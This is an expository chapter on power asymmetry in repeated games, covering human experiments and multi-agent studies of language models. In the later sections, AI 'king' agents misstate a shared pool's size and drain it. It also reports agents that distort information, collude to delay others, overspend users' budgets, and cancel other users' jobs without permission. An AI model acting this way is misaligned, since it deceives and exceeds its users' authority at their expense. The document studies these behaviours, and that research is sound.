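When a game repeats, agents can respond in the next round to what others did in this one. Suppose a dominant agent earns c in every round in which everyone cooperates. If it cheats, it earns d in that round, the others stop cooperating for good, and it earns m in every later round. The agent values next round's income at a fraction δ of the same income now, where δ is below 1 if the agent is impatient or the game might end.

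Cooperating forever is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth d + δm/(1 − δ). The agent does at least as well by cooperating if

δ ≥ (d − c) / (d − m).

With d = 5, c = 3 and m = 1, the threshold is 0.5. The ruler in the last section who could seize the output of open businesses faced the same calculation, with payoffs of 110, 40 and 10 and a threshold of 0.7.

If m rises from 1 to 2.8, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and a 10% chance that the game ends after each round is enough to make the agent cheat. If m is 3 or more, no threat can deter even the most patient agent, because it does as well without the others as with them. Game theory's "folk theorem" shows that repeated interaction can sustain cooperation among patient agents, but it covers only outcomes that give each agent more than it would get if the others punished it as harshly as they could.

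Wealth can raise m, but it makes an agent harder to threaten only if it replaces the others' cooperation. An extra income of 2 a round that arrives whatever happens turns payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 into 7, 5 and 3, and the threshold stays at 0.5. A company that can fly in a new crew when the local one strikes is harder to threaten because it has a higher m but the same payoff from getting along with the local crew.

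In the token game, the other agents' ability to restrain a powerful one depends heavily on what they can take back. Suppose four agents play repeatedly, and one is a king who moves last and can empty the pool. He gets $30 a round if everyone leaves the pool alone, or $40 once if he takes everything. In every later round, the other three take their ten tokens each before he moves, which leaves him ten tokens, or $10. He therefore does better by leaving the pool alone only if his discount factor, δ, is above 10/30, or one third. An ordinary agent in the equal game gains only $2.50 by cheating, so the threshold is a δ of 0.11.

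If the others can take only T tokens between them, the king's threshold is 10/T, which is one half if two of the three punish him. If only one does, the king can take the other 30 tokens every round and earn the same $30 as before, so the threat would not deter him.

### Partners with unequal endowments

*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which one player could be much harder to threaten than the other. In the part with a simple public good, 550 people played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. Each round, the two players received 48 coins between them and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions and split the result equally. A player could respond to a cheater only by contributing less. A cheater who got nothing from the other player still had all of their own coins, so m was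 the player's endowment.

With 24 coins each and a multiplier of 1.6, two players who contribute everything earn 38.4 each, and the threshold for full cooperation is 0.25. The table applies the formula to the richer player in the three versions that gave one player 36 coins and the other 12. In two of these versions, the players' contributions also had different multipliers.

| Multiplier, richer / poorer player | Both give everything (c) | Richer player cheats once (d) | Richer player alone (m) | Threshold | Rounds in which both gave everything |
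| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 / 1.3 | 42.0 | 43.8 | 36 | 0.23 | 43.5% |
| 1.6 / 1.6 | 38.4 | 45.6 | 36 | 0.75 | 26.1% |
| 1.3 / 1.9 | 34.8 | 47.4 | 36 | None works | 18.3% |

Full cooperation was rarer where the threshold was higher. Pairs contributed about 70% of their coins when the players were equal or when the richer player had the higher multiplier, and about 55% when the richer player had the lower one. The formula can't explain all of this, since a threshold of 0.75 should usually be met in a game of 20 rounds or more. Richer players gave more coins but a smaller fraction of what they had, so ideas about fairness probably mattered too.

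Wealth did no damage in the top row because of the richer player's stake. With a multiplier of 1.9, the giver gets back 0.95 of each coin contributed, so giving costs almost nothing. With a multiplier of 1.3, the giver gets back only 0.65. Pairs produced the largest total when the richer player was also more productive, as Hauser and colleagues had found in 2019.

An agent may also be hard to threaten because its partner has little to offer. In the model of Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, two partners can each pay a cost k to help the other. Help from the stronger partner is worth (1 + α)b, and help from the weaker one is worth (1 − α)b. The stronger partner keeps cooperating only if the chance of another round exceeds

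k / ((1 − α)b).

This is the earlier threshold with m = 0. If b = 1 and k = 0.4, two equally strong agents cooperate when the chance of meeting again is above 40%. When α is 0.5, the chance must be above 80%, and when α is 0.6 or more, no chance is high enough. Cooperating would still produce the same total gain, but too little of it would go to the stronger partner.

Colnaghi and colleagues cite several older experiments that fit this prediction. In these experiments, the players with less to gain from cooperation were more tempted to defect. Showing people the payoffs also made them cooperate less in unequal games and more in equal ones.

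### Extortion

So far the subordinate agents have made the threats, but a dominant agent can make them too. Researchers usually study such threats in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can force the two long-run scores into a fixed and unfair relationship, whatever the other player does. For example, an extortioner can arrange that

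her average score − 1 = 3 × (his average score − 1).

She needs to remember only the last round. She cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated in that round, 1/2 if only she did, 7/26 if only he did, and 0 if neither did.

If the victim always defects, he and the extortioner soon score 1 each. If he always cooperates, she averages 3.73 and he averages 1.91, because every point he gains above 1 brings her three. That is the best he can do against her, although fair play would have given him 3. A victim who adjusts his play only to raise his own score therefore learns to submit. The damage to shared welfare is small in this case, since the total falls only from 6 to 5.64. But the victim loses more than half of what he would have gained from fair cooperation, and about two thirds of that loss goes to the extortioner.

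The victim can do better if he understands the extortioner's strategy. If he refuses to cooperate, he loses 0.91 a round and she loses 2.73. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) describes "unbending" strategies that exploit this difference. If the extortioner is also learning, a player who doesn't give in can teach her that she earns more from a fairer split. This works only because the standoff hurts her, so a dominant agent that earns nearly as much without the victim can wait for him to give in.

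Extortion also does badly when everyone tries it. If each of two players insists on three times the other's gain, neither gains anything, and both get 1. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) notes that extortionate strategies are unstable in evolving populations. This is less reassuring when only one agent can extort, because it never faces another extortionist.

Competition for dominance may make extortion more persistent. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, a 2019 experiment with human players, found the effect described in its title. The prize for staying ahead of a rival, discussed in the last section, is a reward of this kind. An agent that could win such a prize may accept losses in a standoff if its rival loses more.

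Sometimes the weaker side submits without any extortion. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and either would rather clear the road alone than stay stuck. Colnaghi and colleagues simulated evolution in this game with partners who were unlikely to meet again. The winning rule was to cooperate with equals and stronger partners but shirk with weaker ones. The weaker driver does the digging, and refusing would only leave both stuck.

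### Resisting together

In the repeated token game, the others lose nothing by punishing the king, because he would take whatever they left. Most real punishment requires serious sacrifice. Strikers lose wages, and rebels may lose their lives, while everyone benefits from a successful strike or revolt whether or not they took part. Joint resistance is therefore a public good, so people have an incentive to let others provide it.

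Suppose a ruler has 100 subjects, and each would gain 20 if the ruler fell. Each subject who joins a revolt loses 5 and raises its chance of success by one percentage point. This adds 20 to the subjects' total expected gain, but only 0.2 of that 20 goes to the person who joins. If all 100 joined, the revolt would certainly succeed and each would be 15 better off. But a subject who cares only about their own payoff stays at home, whatever the others do.

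The problem changes if a revolt needs a minimum number of people. If 60 are enough and 59 achieve nothing, a subject who expects exactly 59 others to join gains 20 by giving up 5. One who expects 40 or 80 others has no reason to join. People then need to know what the others will do, so a ruler can keep them from joining by banning meetings and newspapers, even if they remain just as unhappy with the government.

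In larger groups, each member also has less influence over the rest. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* gives this as one reason that cooperation is hard to establish among many players, especially when they sometimes make mistakes. For example, if one villager in a thousand stops paying taxes in protest, the ruler loses almost nothing, and the other villagers may not realize it's a protest.

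Differences among the subordinate agents also make coordination harder. Wang and colleagues had 554 people play another version of the game, in which both partners received 20 coins if their contributions reached a set level, and nothing extra otherwise. Pairs with unequal endowments reached the level less often, whichever player was more productive. They did particularly badly in the first few rounds, when many gave too much or too little. The researchers suggest that a richer player may think it fair for both to give the same amount, while a poorer one may prefer that both give the same proportion of their endowments.

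That experiment had no dominant agent, so it is only indirect evidence about resistance. But it suggests that a landowner and a laborer could both want a ruler gone and still fail to agree on who should take the risks. Wang's pairs also had many rounds to resolve their disagreement, while people whose revolt fails may not get another chance.

### Paying a few backers

A ruler can stay in power without satisfying everyone who might resist. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out the selectorate theory, in which a leader stays in office by keeping the support of a "winning coalition", the people whose backing is essential, such as senior officers in a dictatorship. The leader draws this coalition from the selectorate, the larger group of people with some say in who rules.

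Let the ruler's revenue be R, the winning coalition W people and the selectorate S people. A challenger could offer each of W backers up to R/W. But a current backer who switches sides can't be sure of a place in the new coalition, and the theory puts the chance at W/S. So switching is worth (W/S) × (R/W), or R/S. The ruler can keep every backer loyal by paying each of them slightly more than that, and has almost

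R × (1 − W/S)

left to spend as they like.

A ruler with a revenue of 1,000, a selectorate of 100 and a coalition of 10 pays each backer 10 and keeps 900. If the ruler needs 50 backers to stay in office, only 500 is left. The ruler also keeps 500 with a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 20, because each backer then has an even chance of keeping their place under a challenger and must be paid 50. A ruler is safest when they need few backers and have many possible replacements for them. Under the tsars, only aristocrats could hold senior government posts, but Stalin could promote almost anyone, so each of his subordinates was easy to replace.

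The size of the coalition also affects whether the ruler provides public goods. Consider a water system that costs 100 and is worth 5 to each of 100 people. A ruler with 10 backers can give each of them 10 in cash instead, so the ruler doesn't build it, even though it would be worth five times its cost. With 50 backers, the same money would give each only 2 in cash, so the water system is the cheaper way to keep their support. Other things being equal, a ruler who needs more backers treats everyone better, including people outside the coalition.

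Jessica Weeks objected in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that the members of small coalitions often have power of their own, based on seniority or competence, and don't necessarily lose it when the ruler falls. In the example, if each of the ten backers has a 60% rather than a 10% chance of keeping their place under a challenger, the ruler has to pay each one 60 and keeps 400 instead of 900. A ruler therefore has reason to fill important positions with people who would have no power without the ruler's favor.

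### Bosses and kings

Cox and colleagues tested what happens when nobody can threaten or pay the dominant agent. Their subjects were 280 undergraduates at Georgia State University and Indiana University, in 70 groups of four. Each group played once, and the payment procedure hid each person's choices from the experimenters and the other players, so nobody had to fear revenge and only their own scruples could restrain them.

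Groups played either the common-pool game or the matching public-good game, as equals, with a boss or with a king, which made six treatments. Equals all chose at the same time. With a boss, three players chose first, and the boss saw the result before choosing under the same limit as everyone else. A king also moved last, but he could take everything left in the pool or, in the public-good game, everything the others had put into the fund.

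In every treatment, the group's total could range from $40 to $120, and it would be $40 if all players were purely selfish. As in the equal game, each $3 token a king takes brings him $1 and costs him 75 cents, so a selfish king empties the pool. Selfish first movers expect this, so they take their own ten tokens while they can.

The king makes generosity riskier. In the equal game, an agent that takes nothing still gets $7.50 when the other three take all they can. If a king takes everything, that agent gets nothing.

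Equal groups did about the same in both games. Groups with a boss earned less on average, and groups with a king earned less still and had the common pool that came closest to complete ruin. The table gives the p-values for the main comparisons. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two treatments had the same effect.

| Comparison | Whole group | First movers only |
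| --- | --- | --- |
| Public good: equals and boss | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Public good: equals and king | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Public good: boss and king | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Common pool: equals and boss | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Common pool: equals and king | below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Common pool: boss and king | below 0.01 | 0.13 |
| King: public good and common pool | 0.04 | 0.28 |

A king clearly did damage in both games. The evidence that a boss did is much weaker, and in the common-pool game there is no sign that moving last did any harm by itself. The last player's freedom to take without limit hurt these groups most.

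Some of the loss came from the first movers, who cooperated less under a king than among equals. Each could have left $30 in the common pool but left $13.41 on average. This was sensible self-protection, but it wasted value because every $3 a first mover took out of the pool became $1.

The kings took an average of $48.16 from the common pool, out of about $70 that the others had left. The paper's text gives the amounts taken as $18.16 from the common pool and 63 cents in the public-good game. But for the common pool, the chart behind these figures plots $30 minus the amount each king took, which averaged −$18.16. This adjustment puts the two games on the same scale, because taking the first $30 from the pool has the same effect on payoffs as keeping one's own $10 in the public-good game.

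These averages are enough to work out roughly what each player earned in three of the treatments.

| Treatment | Last mover | Each of the others | Group total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boss, public good | $21 | $20 | $80 |
| King, public good | $22 | $16 | $71 |
| King, common pool | $22 | $11 | $55 |

The last mover earned about the same in all three, and less than the $30 that everyone would have had if all four had cooperated fully. Kings took much more from the common pool than from the public good, but each extra $3 brought them only 25 cents after their own share of the loss, and they found less left to take. Their extra power made the others poorer without making the kings noticeably richer. (The boss figures come from only seven groups, so small differences between the rows mean little.)

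Kings took more from the common pool than from the public-good fund, even though the payoffs were the same in both games. A theory in which people care only about who ends up with what, whether selfishly or generously, predicts the same behavior in both. Cox and colleagues explain the difference by reciprocity, since the same amount of money can look generous in one game and greedy in the other. The public-good fund starts empty, so anything the king finds there is a gift from the others. The common pool starts full, so anything missing is something they took.

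The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. Reciprocity also implies a king should be kinder when the others have been more generous. Cox and colleagues found no significant link between what the first movers left and what the last mover did, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The kings may instead have felt worse about taking money that particular people had contributed than about emptying a pool that belonged to nobody.

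The researchers doubled the number of groups with kings after seeing a striking difference between the two king games, to rule out chance in a small sample. But they kept the original groups in the analysis, and results that prompt a follow-up because they are striking tend to be exaggerated. The p-value of 0.04 for that difference is therefore less reliable than it would otherwise be, though the gap between kings and equals is less doubtful.

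*Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2013), a published version of the work, presents the two games as different ways to lose value. People fail to create value in a provision game, such as the public-good game, and destroy existing value in an appropriation game, such as the common-pool game.

Students who play once for a few dollars are a poor model of a ruler with a future to protect, and so are the language models that Borah later put in the same roles. *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) addressed part of this problem by having groups play repeatedly. The dominant player had better information and could take what others had provided or left. Groups with a dominant player still did worse than groups of equals, especially in the appropriation game. First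 movers earned less than the dominant player in that game, but not in the provision game. People gave more when others gave more, so a dominant player who took a lot may have discouraged others from cooperating.

Repetition makes threats possible. By the earlier formula, a king with a δ above one third would have reason to hold back if he expected the other three to punish him. The result suggests that people don't reliably create that expectation. They may fail to agree on a response, or the king may not believe they will carry it out.

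### Power to punish without power to take

Other kinds of unequal power seem to do less harm. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) studied a public-good game in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Punishing cost everyone the same, but in four of the six versions of the game, some players could reduce others' earnings by more. Controlling for the average strength of punishment, groups with unequal power were as cooperative and efficient as groups with equal power.

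Nikiforakis and colleagues found that strong players contributed about as much as weak players, punished more and earned more. In an earlier working paper on the project, Nikiforakis and colleagues reported that strong players contributed less than weak ones, although unequal punishment still kept cooperation from decaying. It is therefore unclear whether people with more power to punish contribute their share, but groups sustained cooperation in both versions.

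Different incentives can explain the contrast with kings. A king gains directly from what he takes. A strong punisher pays to punish someone and can't keep what the victim loses, so the main material reason to punish is to make others contribute more, which benefits the whole group. The weak players could also still punish the strong ones to some extent, so these results don't show what would happen if one player could punish everyone else and nobody could punish back.

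## Experiments with AI agents in unequal positions

In Borah's simulation, SovSim, AI agents played the same game as the people in Cox and colleagues' experiment, with the same bosses, kings and subordinates. The students who played kings made one choice each and didn't have to explain it, but the agents played many rounds and wrote out their reasoning before every move.

### Twelve rounds with a king

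In SovSim, four copies of one language model share a pool worth $120. In each round, an agent can take money out in multiples of $3, and it earns

(amount it takes) / 3 + (amount left after all four have moved) / 4.

The payoffs are the same as in the token game, but the pool grows back. After each round, the amount left doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 is left, the pool collapses. A group can therefore take $60 every round, or $15 each, without shrinking the pool. The agents know that the game lasts twelve rounds.

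Borah ran four versions. The first three match the human common-pool games with equals, with a boss and with a king. As in those games, the boss or king moves last, and only the king can take more than $30 in a round. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and the others don't see the true figure.

Each of eleven models played each version five times. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

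| Model (developer) | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 (Mistral) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
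| Grok-4.1 (xAI) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash (Google) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All runs | 52 of 55 | 36 of 55 | 15 of 55 | 7 of 55 |
| Average group payoff | $894 | $712 | $340 | $249 |

Borah calculated the percentage fall in each model's survival compared with when the agents were equals, then averaged the results across models. The average fall was 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who can misreport.

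The payoffs in the last row measure shared welfare better than survival does, because a pool counts as surviving even if the agents empty it in the final round. Several groups of equals earned exactly $920, the payoff when four agents each take $15 for eleven rounds and $30 in the last. A group would earn $1,440 if nobody ever took anything. The study also reports an "efficiency" score, but this rises as a group takes more, up to $60 a round, even though taking more lowers the group's total payoff. GPT-5 agents in equal positions got a perfect score with $925, while GPT-4o agents in equal positions got 0.81 with $1,052.

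A boss did harm in only some models. Six of the eleven models kept the pool from running out in every run with a boss, and five of those six earned more than they did as equals, though usually only slightly. Similarly, in the human experiment, a boss had no clear effect on the common pool. A king did much more damage. Kings running on Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B emptied the pool in the first round of every run, which left their groups with $40.

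### Kings who acted against their own interest

A king who empties the pool immediately usually hurts himself too. If the three peasants (SovSim's name for a king's subordinates) take $6 each in every round, the king has $102 to divide between himself and the pool.

| King's plan | King earns | Each peasant earns | Group total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take everything in the first round | $34.00 | $2.00 | $40 |
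| Take nothing until the last round, then everything | $314.50 | $304.50 | $1,228 |
| Take $42 a round, then everything in the last round | $353.00 | $189.00 | $920 |

The third plan is the most profitable against these peasants. As in the token game, the king gains 25 cents from each $3 he takes, so he profits by taking anything that will grow back anyway. But once the pool is down to $60, taking another $3 would also shrink the next round's pool by $6, which would cost him at least $1.50 more. A selfish king therefore has a reason to protect half of the pool when it regrows, even though his stake is only a quarter.

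In one run, the king, played by GPT-4o-mini, found $78 in the pool, took $72 and earned $25.50. If he had taken $18 a round until the last round and the peasants had gone on as before, he would have earned $257. In his written reasoning, he compared only his payoffs from taking different amounts in that round.

Borah gave six of the models separate tests of 50 questions each and found that they could do the arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, and all six preferred a profitable long-term plan to grabbing resources immediately in at least 92% of cases. So at least some kings understood the game but failed to use what they knew.

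Some of this may be due to the instructions. The published prompts give each agent a formula for "your payoff this month" but no instruction to maximize its total over twelve months, and they leave out the rule that a pool below $12 dies. A king that maximized its payoff for the month was arguably pursuing the only goal it had been given. But other models given the same instructions planned further ahead, so the wording can't explain the whole difference.

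### When the peasants give up first

Emptying the pool is sometimes reasonable. If the peasants take $30 each, only $30 remains when the king moves. He can take it and earn $10, or leave it and earn $7.50. If he leaves it, the $30 would double to $60, but the peasants could take all of that before his next turn. He should take the money unless he expects his restraint to change their behavior.

Peasants running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often took the maximum because they expected the king to take whatever they left. One o4-mini peasant argued that, with a known last round and no enforceable agreement, everyone would grab as much as possible from the start. It makes sense for both sides to take what they can if they expect the worst of each other, so better reasoning can make the outcome worse when it starts from pessimistic assumptions about the other agents.

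Llama-3.3-70B's groups failed in a different way. Its peasants calculated that the group could safely take $60 and took $15 each, but the king took $60 alone. This left $15, which doubled to $30. In the next round the peasants took what they considered a moderate $9 each, and the pool collapsed. They had used the right rule when the pool was full but didn't adjust it when the pool shrank.

Kings with unlimited control sometimes held back. The most encouraging case is Gemini-3.1-Flash. Its peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, but its king took less than his share in all but one, and all five pools survived. In one run, GPT-4o's king took nothing in the first round and wrote that he wanted to signal his commitment to sustainability.

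Across all eleven models, pools ran out sooner when the dominant agent took a larger share of what it found (a correlation of −0.86). This is partly true by definition, since a dominant agent that takes everything ends the game. We can't tell from the correlation whether the dominant agent was greedy, short-sighted or responding to greed among the other agents.

### How far the results extend

AI models learn from stories in which kings are often greedy, so they might have been imitating those stories. Borah checked this by rerunning the king game with labels such as "Agent A" and "Agent D". GPT-4o-mini still destroyed the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five. This is good evidence that the royal label didn't determine how those two models behaved, but they were the extremes among the six in the main analysis. A label could matter more for a model that behaves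 less consistently.

The main experiment also provides less evidence than its number of runs suggests, because each model always gave its most likely answer and repeated runs were often nearly identical. For five of the eleven models, all five runs with a king produced the same group payoff, so those runs provide little more evidence than a single run. Further tests with more random answers gave similar results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o lost one pool in five at the higher randomness settings.

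Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may plan better. Every agent in a group was a copy of the same model, whereas a real dominant agent may be more capable than the others. The agents could not talk to each other, and they could punish others only by taking more themselves. SovSim shows that AI agents that share a pool successfully as equals may fail when one has unlimited control, but the effect may be much larger or smaller in other settings.

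AI agents can also drain a shared resource without any dominant agent. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied four equal agents sharing an electricity reserve that refilled at different speeds. Each agent had spare power by day and needed power at night. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going, and the agents could not talk to each other. The agents were copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

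All three models preserved the reserve when the group's needs did not exceed its fastest refill rate. When needs were 20% higher, the models drew too much. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest, which left the agents with less power later. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely selfish agents would have sustained the reserve if they had valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's. The agents behaved as if they valued future supply much less than that.

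The equal agents in SovSim had an easier task because the pool refilled completely even if they took half of it every round. Their success is therefore weak evidence that equal AI agents can manage a scarce resource. Some of the damage under SovSim's kings probably came from the same short-sightedness, which is more dangerous in an agent that can empty the pool in one move.

### What the kings gained by misreporting

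When SovSim's king could announce the size of the pool, it gave a false number in 108 of 115 rounds (93.9%) across six models. Kings running on GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B never gave the true number, while o3's gave it in 4 of 43 rounds and o4-mini's in 3 of 6.

The rate is less alarming than it sounds because Borah told the king that the announcement did not need to be true, asked for its "strategy" and warned the peasants that the figure might be false. This resembles bluffing in a card game more than deceiving people who expect honesty. The result shows that the models readily misled others when permitted to, but not that they would do so without permission.

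Kings running on five of the six models usually understated the pool, which can persuade the peasants to take less. Suppose each peasant takes an eighth of the announced pool, the sustainable share for one of four agents, rounded down to a multiple of $3. If the king truthfully announces $120, all four can take $15 and earn $20 each. If he announces $80 instead, each peasant takes only $9, and the king can take $33 while still leaving $60 to grow back. He then earns $26 and each peasant earns $18, so the lie moves $6 from the peasants to the king but leaves total earnings at $80.

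The statistics for the six models fit this example. Letting the king misreport raised its share of what remained by about nine percentage points and made payoffs more unequal. But pools lasted only 0.7 fewer rounds on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The effect on some models may be much larger than the average, though. Gemini-3.1-Flash, which was not in that analysis, preserved every pool under an ordinary king and lost every pool by the third round when the king could misreport.

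A false announcement may also be an attempt to protect the pool. In one run, o3's king announced $80 instead of $120 and then took nothing, reasoning that a full pool would pay more over the remaining rounds. At least one peasant recognized the announcement as false because the instructions had already given the value as $120. GPT-4o-mini's king did worse by announcing $150, more than the pool could ever hold.

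Checking announcements did not keep the pools from collapsing. On a separate test, o4-mini identified every false announcement, yet its groups lasted only 1.2 rounds on average. Its peasants took close to the maximum even when they knew the true size of the pool. In other settings, a warning might let subordinate agents organize or leave, but SovSim's peasants had no way to do either.

### Were the AI kings greedier than people?

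The 19 human kings took $48.16 on average, but Borah used a figure of $18.16, which leaves out the first $30 (see the last section). Borah compared this with the AI kings' first round and concluded that GPT-4o was the closest to people. Its kings took $17.40 on average, while kings on two other models took three to four times as much.

The description of the peasants contains a similar mistake. According to the study, the human peasants together left $13.41 in the pool, but three peasants who can take at most $30 each always leave at least $30 of the $120. The figure is what each peasant left of a $30 allowance. The AI figures seem to use the same scale, since GPT-4o's peasants took $12 each and are listed as leaving $18. The comparison of peasants is therefore still valid, unlike the comparison of kings.

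With these corrections, the averages look roughly like this:

| King | Found in the pool | Took | Share taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | $84 | $17 | 21% |
| o3 | $61 | $13 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $73 | $26 | 35% |
| Human | $70 | $48 | 69% |
| o4-mini | $39 | $29 | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $75 | $60 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $76 | $73 | 96% |

GPT-4o's kings took about a third as much as the human kings, and GPT-4o-mini's took about one and a half times as much.

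Even this comparison makes the AI kings look better than it should, because the humans played only once and had no future income to protect. SovSim's last round is closer to the human game, and in that round GPT-4o took about $75 as king, well above the human average. It wrote, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability." Its earlier restraint seems to have come mainly from protecting future income, as in Olson's account of a bandit who stays.

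### Bargaining from a stronger position

A dominant agent can profit from other agents without controlling a pool if it knows more than they do or is better at bargaining. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied several forms of this in simulated markets and workplaces. In one, an agent knows its bargaining partner's limits and uses them to choose an opening offer that captures as much of the gain as possible. In another, an agent in a chain of workers leaves out or distorts information to raise its own payoff, and the agents after it act on the false report.

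They also had agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time, with the option to pay a fee for a better place in the queue. Two agents sometimes favored each other and kept delaying the rest. Often, warnings to behave fairly did not stop this as long as the agents still gained from it. This suggests that a few agents can become dominant through better information or connections, even when all start with the same formal rights.

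SovSim's peasants often expected too little of their king, but subordinate agents may also be too willing to follow a leader. When Huang and colleagues presented one agent as an authority, others dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted the authority's position.

Differences in ability between agents can have similar effects. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had AI agents negotiate the prices of consumer products for buyers and sellers. Stronger models tended to get better deals, and some agents spent more than their user's budget. A user with a weaker agent can therefore lose money even when everyone follows the rules.

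This reduces shared welfare if it prevents worthwhile deals. Suppose an item costs a seller $60, and a buyer is equally likely to value it at $70 or $100. The seller's agent must set a final price without knowing which. It would always sell at $70 and earn $10, but at $100 it would sell half the time and earn $20 on average, so it charges $100. A buyer who values the item at $70 doesn't buy it, and the average total gain is $20 instead of the possible $25.

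Now suppose the seller's agent can work out what each buyer would pay. It charges one buyer $70 and the other $100, and both deals go through. The average total gain rises to $25, but the seller gets all of it. Better information for a dominant agent can increase the total gain while leaving the others with none of it. It is more likely to reduce the total when the weaker side stops trading to protect itself, or when a false report leads other agents to make bad decisions.

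### Agents that took over a territory

Before these experiments with language models, the 2017 paper *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* showed how unequal access to a resource can develop among agents with equal abilities. Julien Pérolat and colleagues had agents learn by trial and error to gather apples in a simple video game. Apples grew back faster when more apples were nearby, and not at all once a patch was bare. Agents could also fire a beam that briefly removed a rival from the game.

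The agents first became so good at gathering that they stripped the patches. Later they learned to use the beam more, which left fewer of them gathering at any moment and let the apples recover. On some maps, walls left a patch with only one entrance. Some agents learned to guard the entrance and keep the others out, so they could let apples regrow without losing them.

The agent guarding a patch was in much the same position as the sole owner of a fishery. Keeping the others out gave it more control and a larger stake in the patch, because it would later gather the apples it left. This can protect a resource, but the excluded agents get nothing from it. SovSim's king has control but lacks the larger stake, because he gets only a quarter of what he leaves in the pool.

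### One agent that serves everyone

Concentrated control may work better when the agent in charge has no interest of its own. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared groups in which each user had a separate AI agent with a single "coordinator" that served all the users. Their 77 scenarios covered four kinds of shared resource:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
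- Four programmers need to get bug fixes into a shared codebase before a deadline, but there aren't enough testing machines for all of them.
- Urgent patients need same-day appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent has to move another patient and find that person a new time.
- A group places a food order or books a trip together, and one user has a particular request.

The table gives the average results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, two Anthropic models, when the separate agents could message each other.

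| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents (Opus / Sonnet) | Coordinator (Opus / Sonnet) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the maximum | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% |
| Testing machines | Value of finished fixes, as a share of the maximum | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 71% / 65% | 84% / 74% |

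In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator met the user's request about twice as often as the separate agents. It also outperformed them with the OpenAI models that Paliskara and colleagues tested in that setting.

The coordinator decides everything, so by the definition used here it has even more control than SovSim's king. But it doesn't work for any one of the competing users, and it receives everyone's requests, so its position is close to that of Scott's sole owner. These results are good evidence that concentrated control doesn't necessarily harm shared welfare, though they don't show what would happen if the coordinator also worked for one of the users.

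Some of the separate agents' problems had causes other than selfishness. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. In the scenarios where information arrived in pieces, Opus 5's agents failed to get some patients an appointment in time. In 80% of those cases, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

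Agents running on OpenAI's models and on the Chinese model Qwen3.8-max often canceled or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without it. The interference may have helped by freeing resources for more important jobs, but the owners of the canceled jobs had not agreed to give them up.

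Paliskara and colleagues also found that a coordinator's advantage does not always depend on control. For the computing budget, they added a leader with no jobs of its own, and the group did better even when the leader could only give advice. Groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator when their leader was told to rank jobs by value. The programmers did not even need a leader. When Opus 5's separate agents knew which fixes mattered most, they achieved about 97% of the maximum value, compared with 92% for the coordinator.

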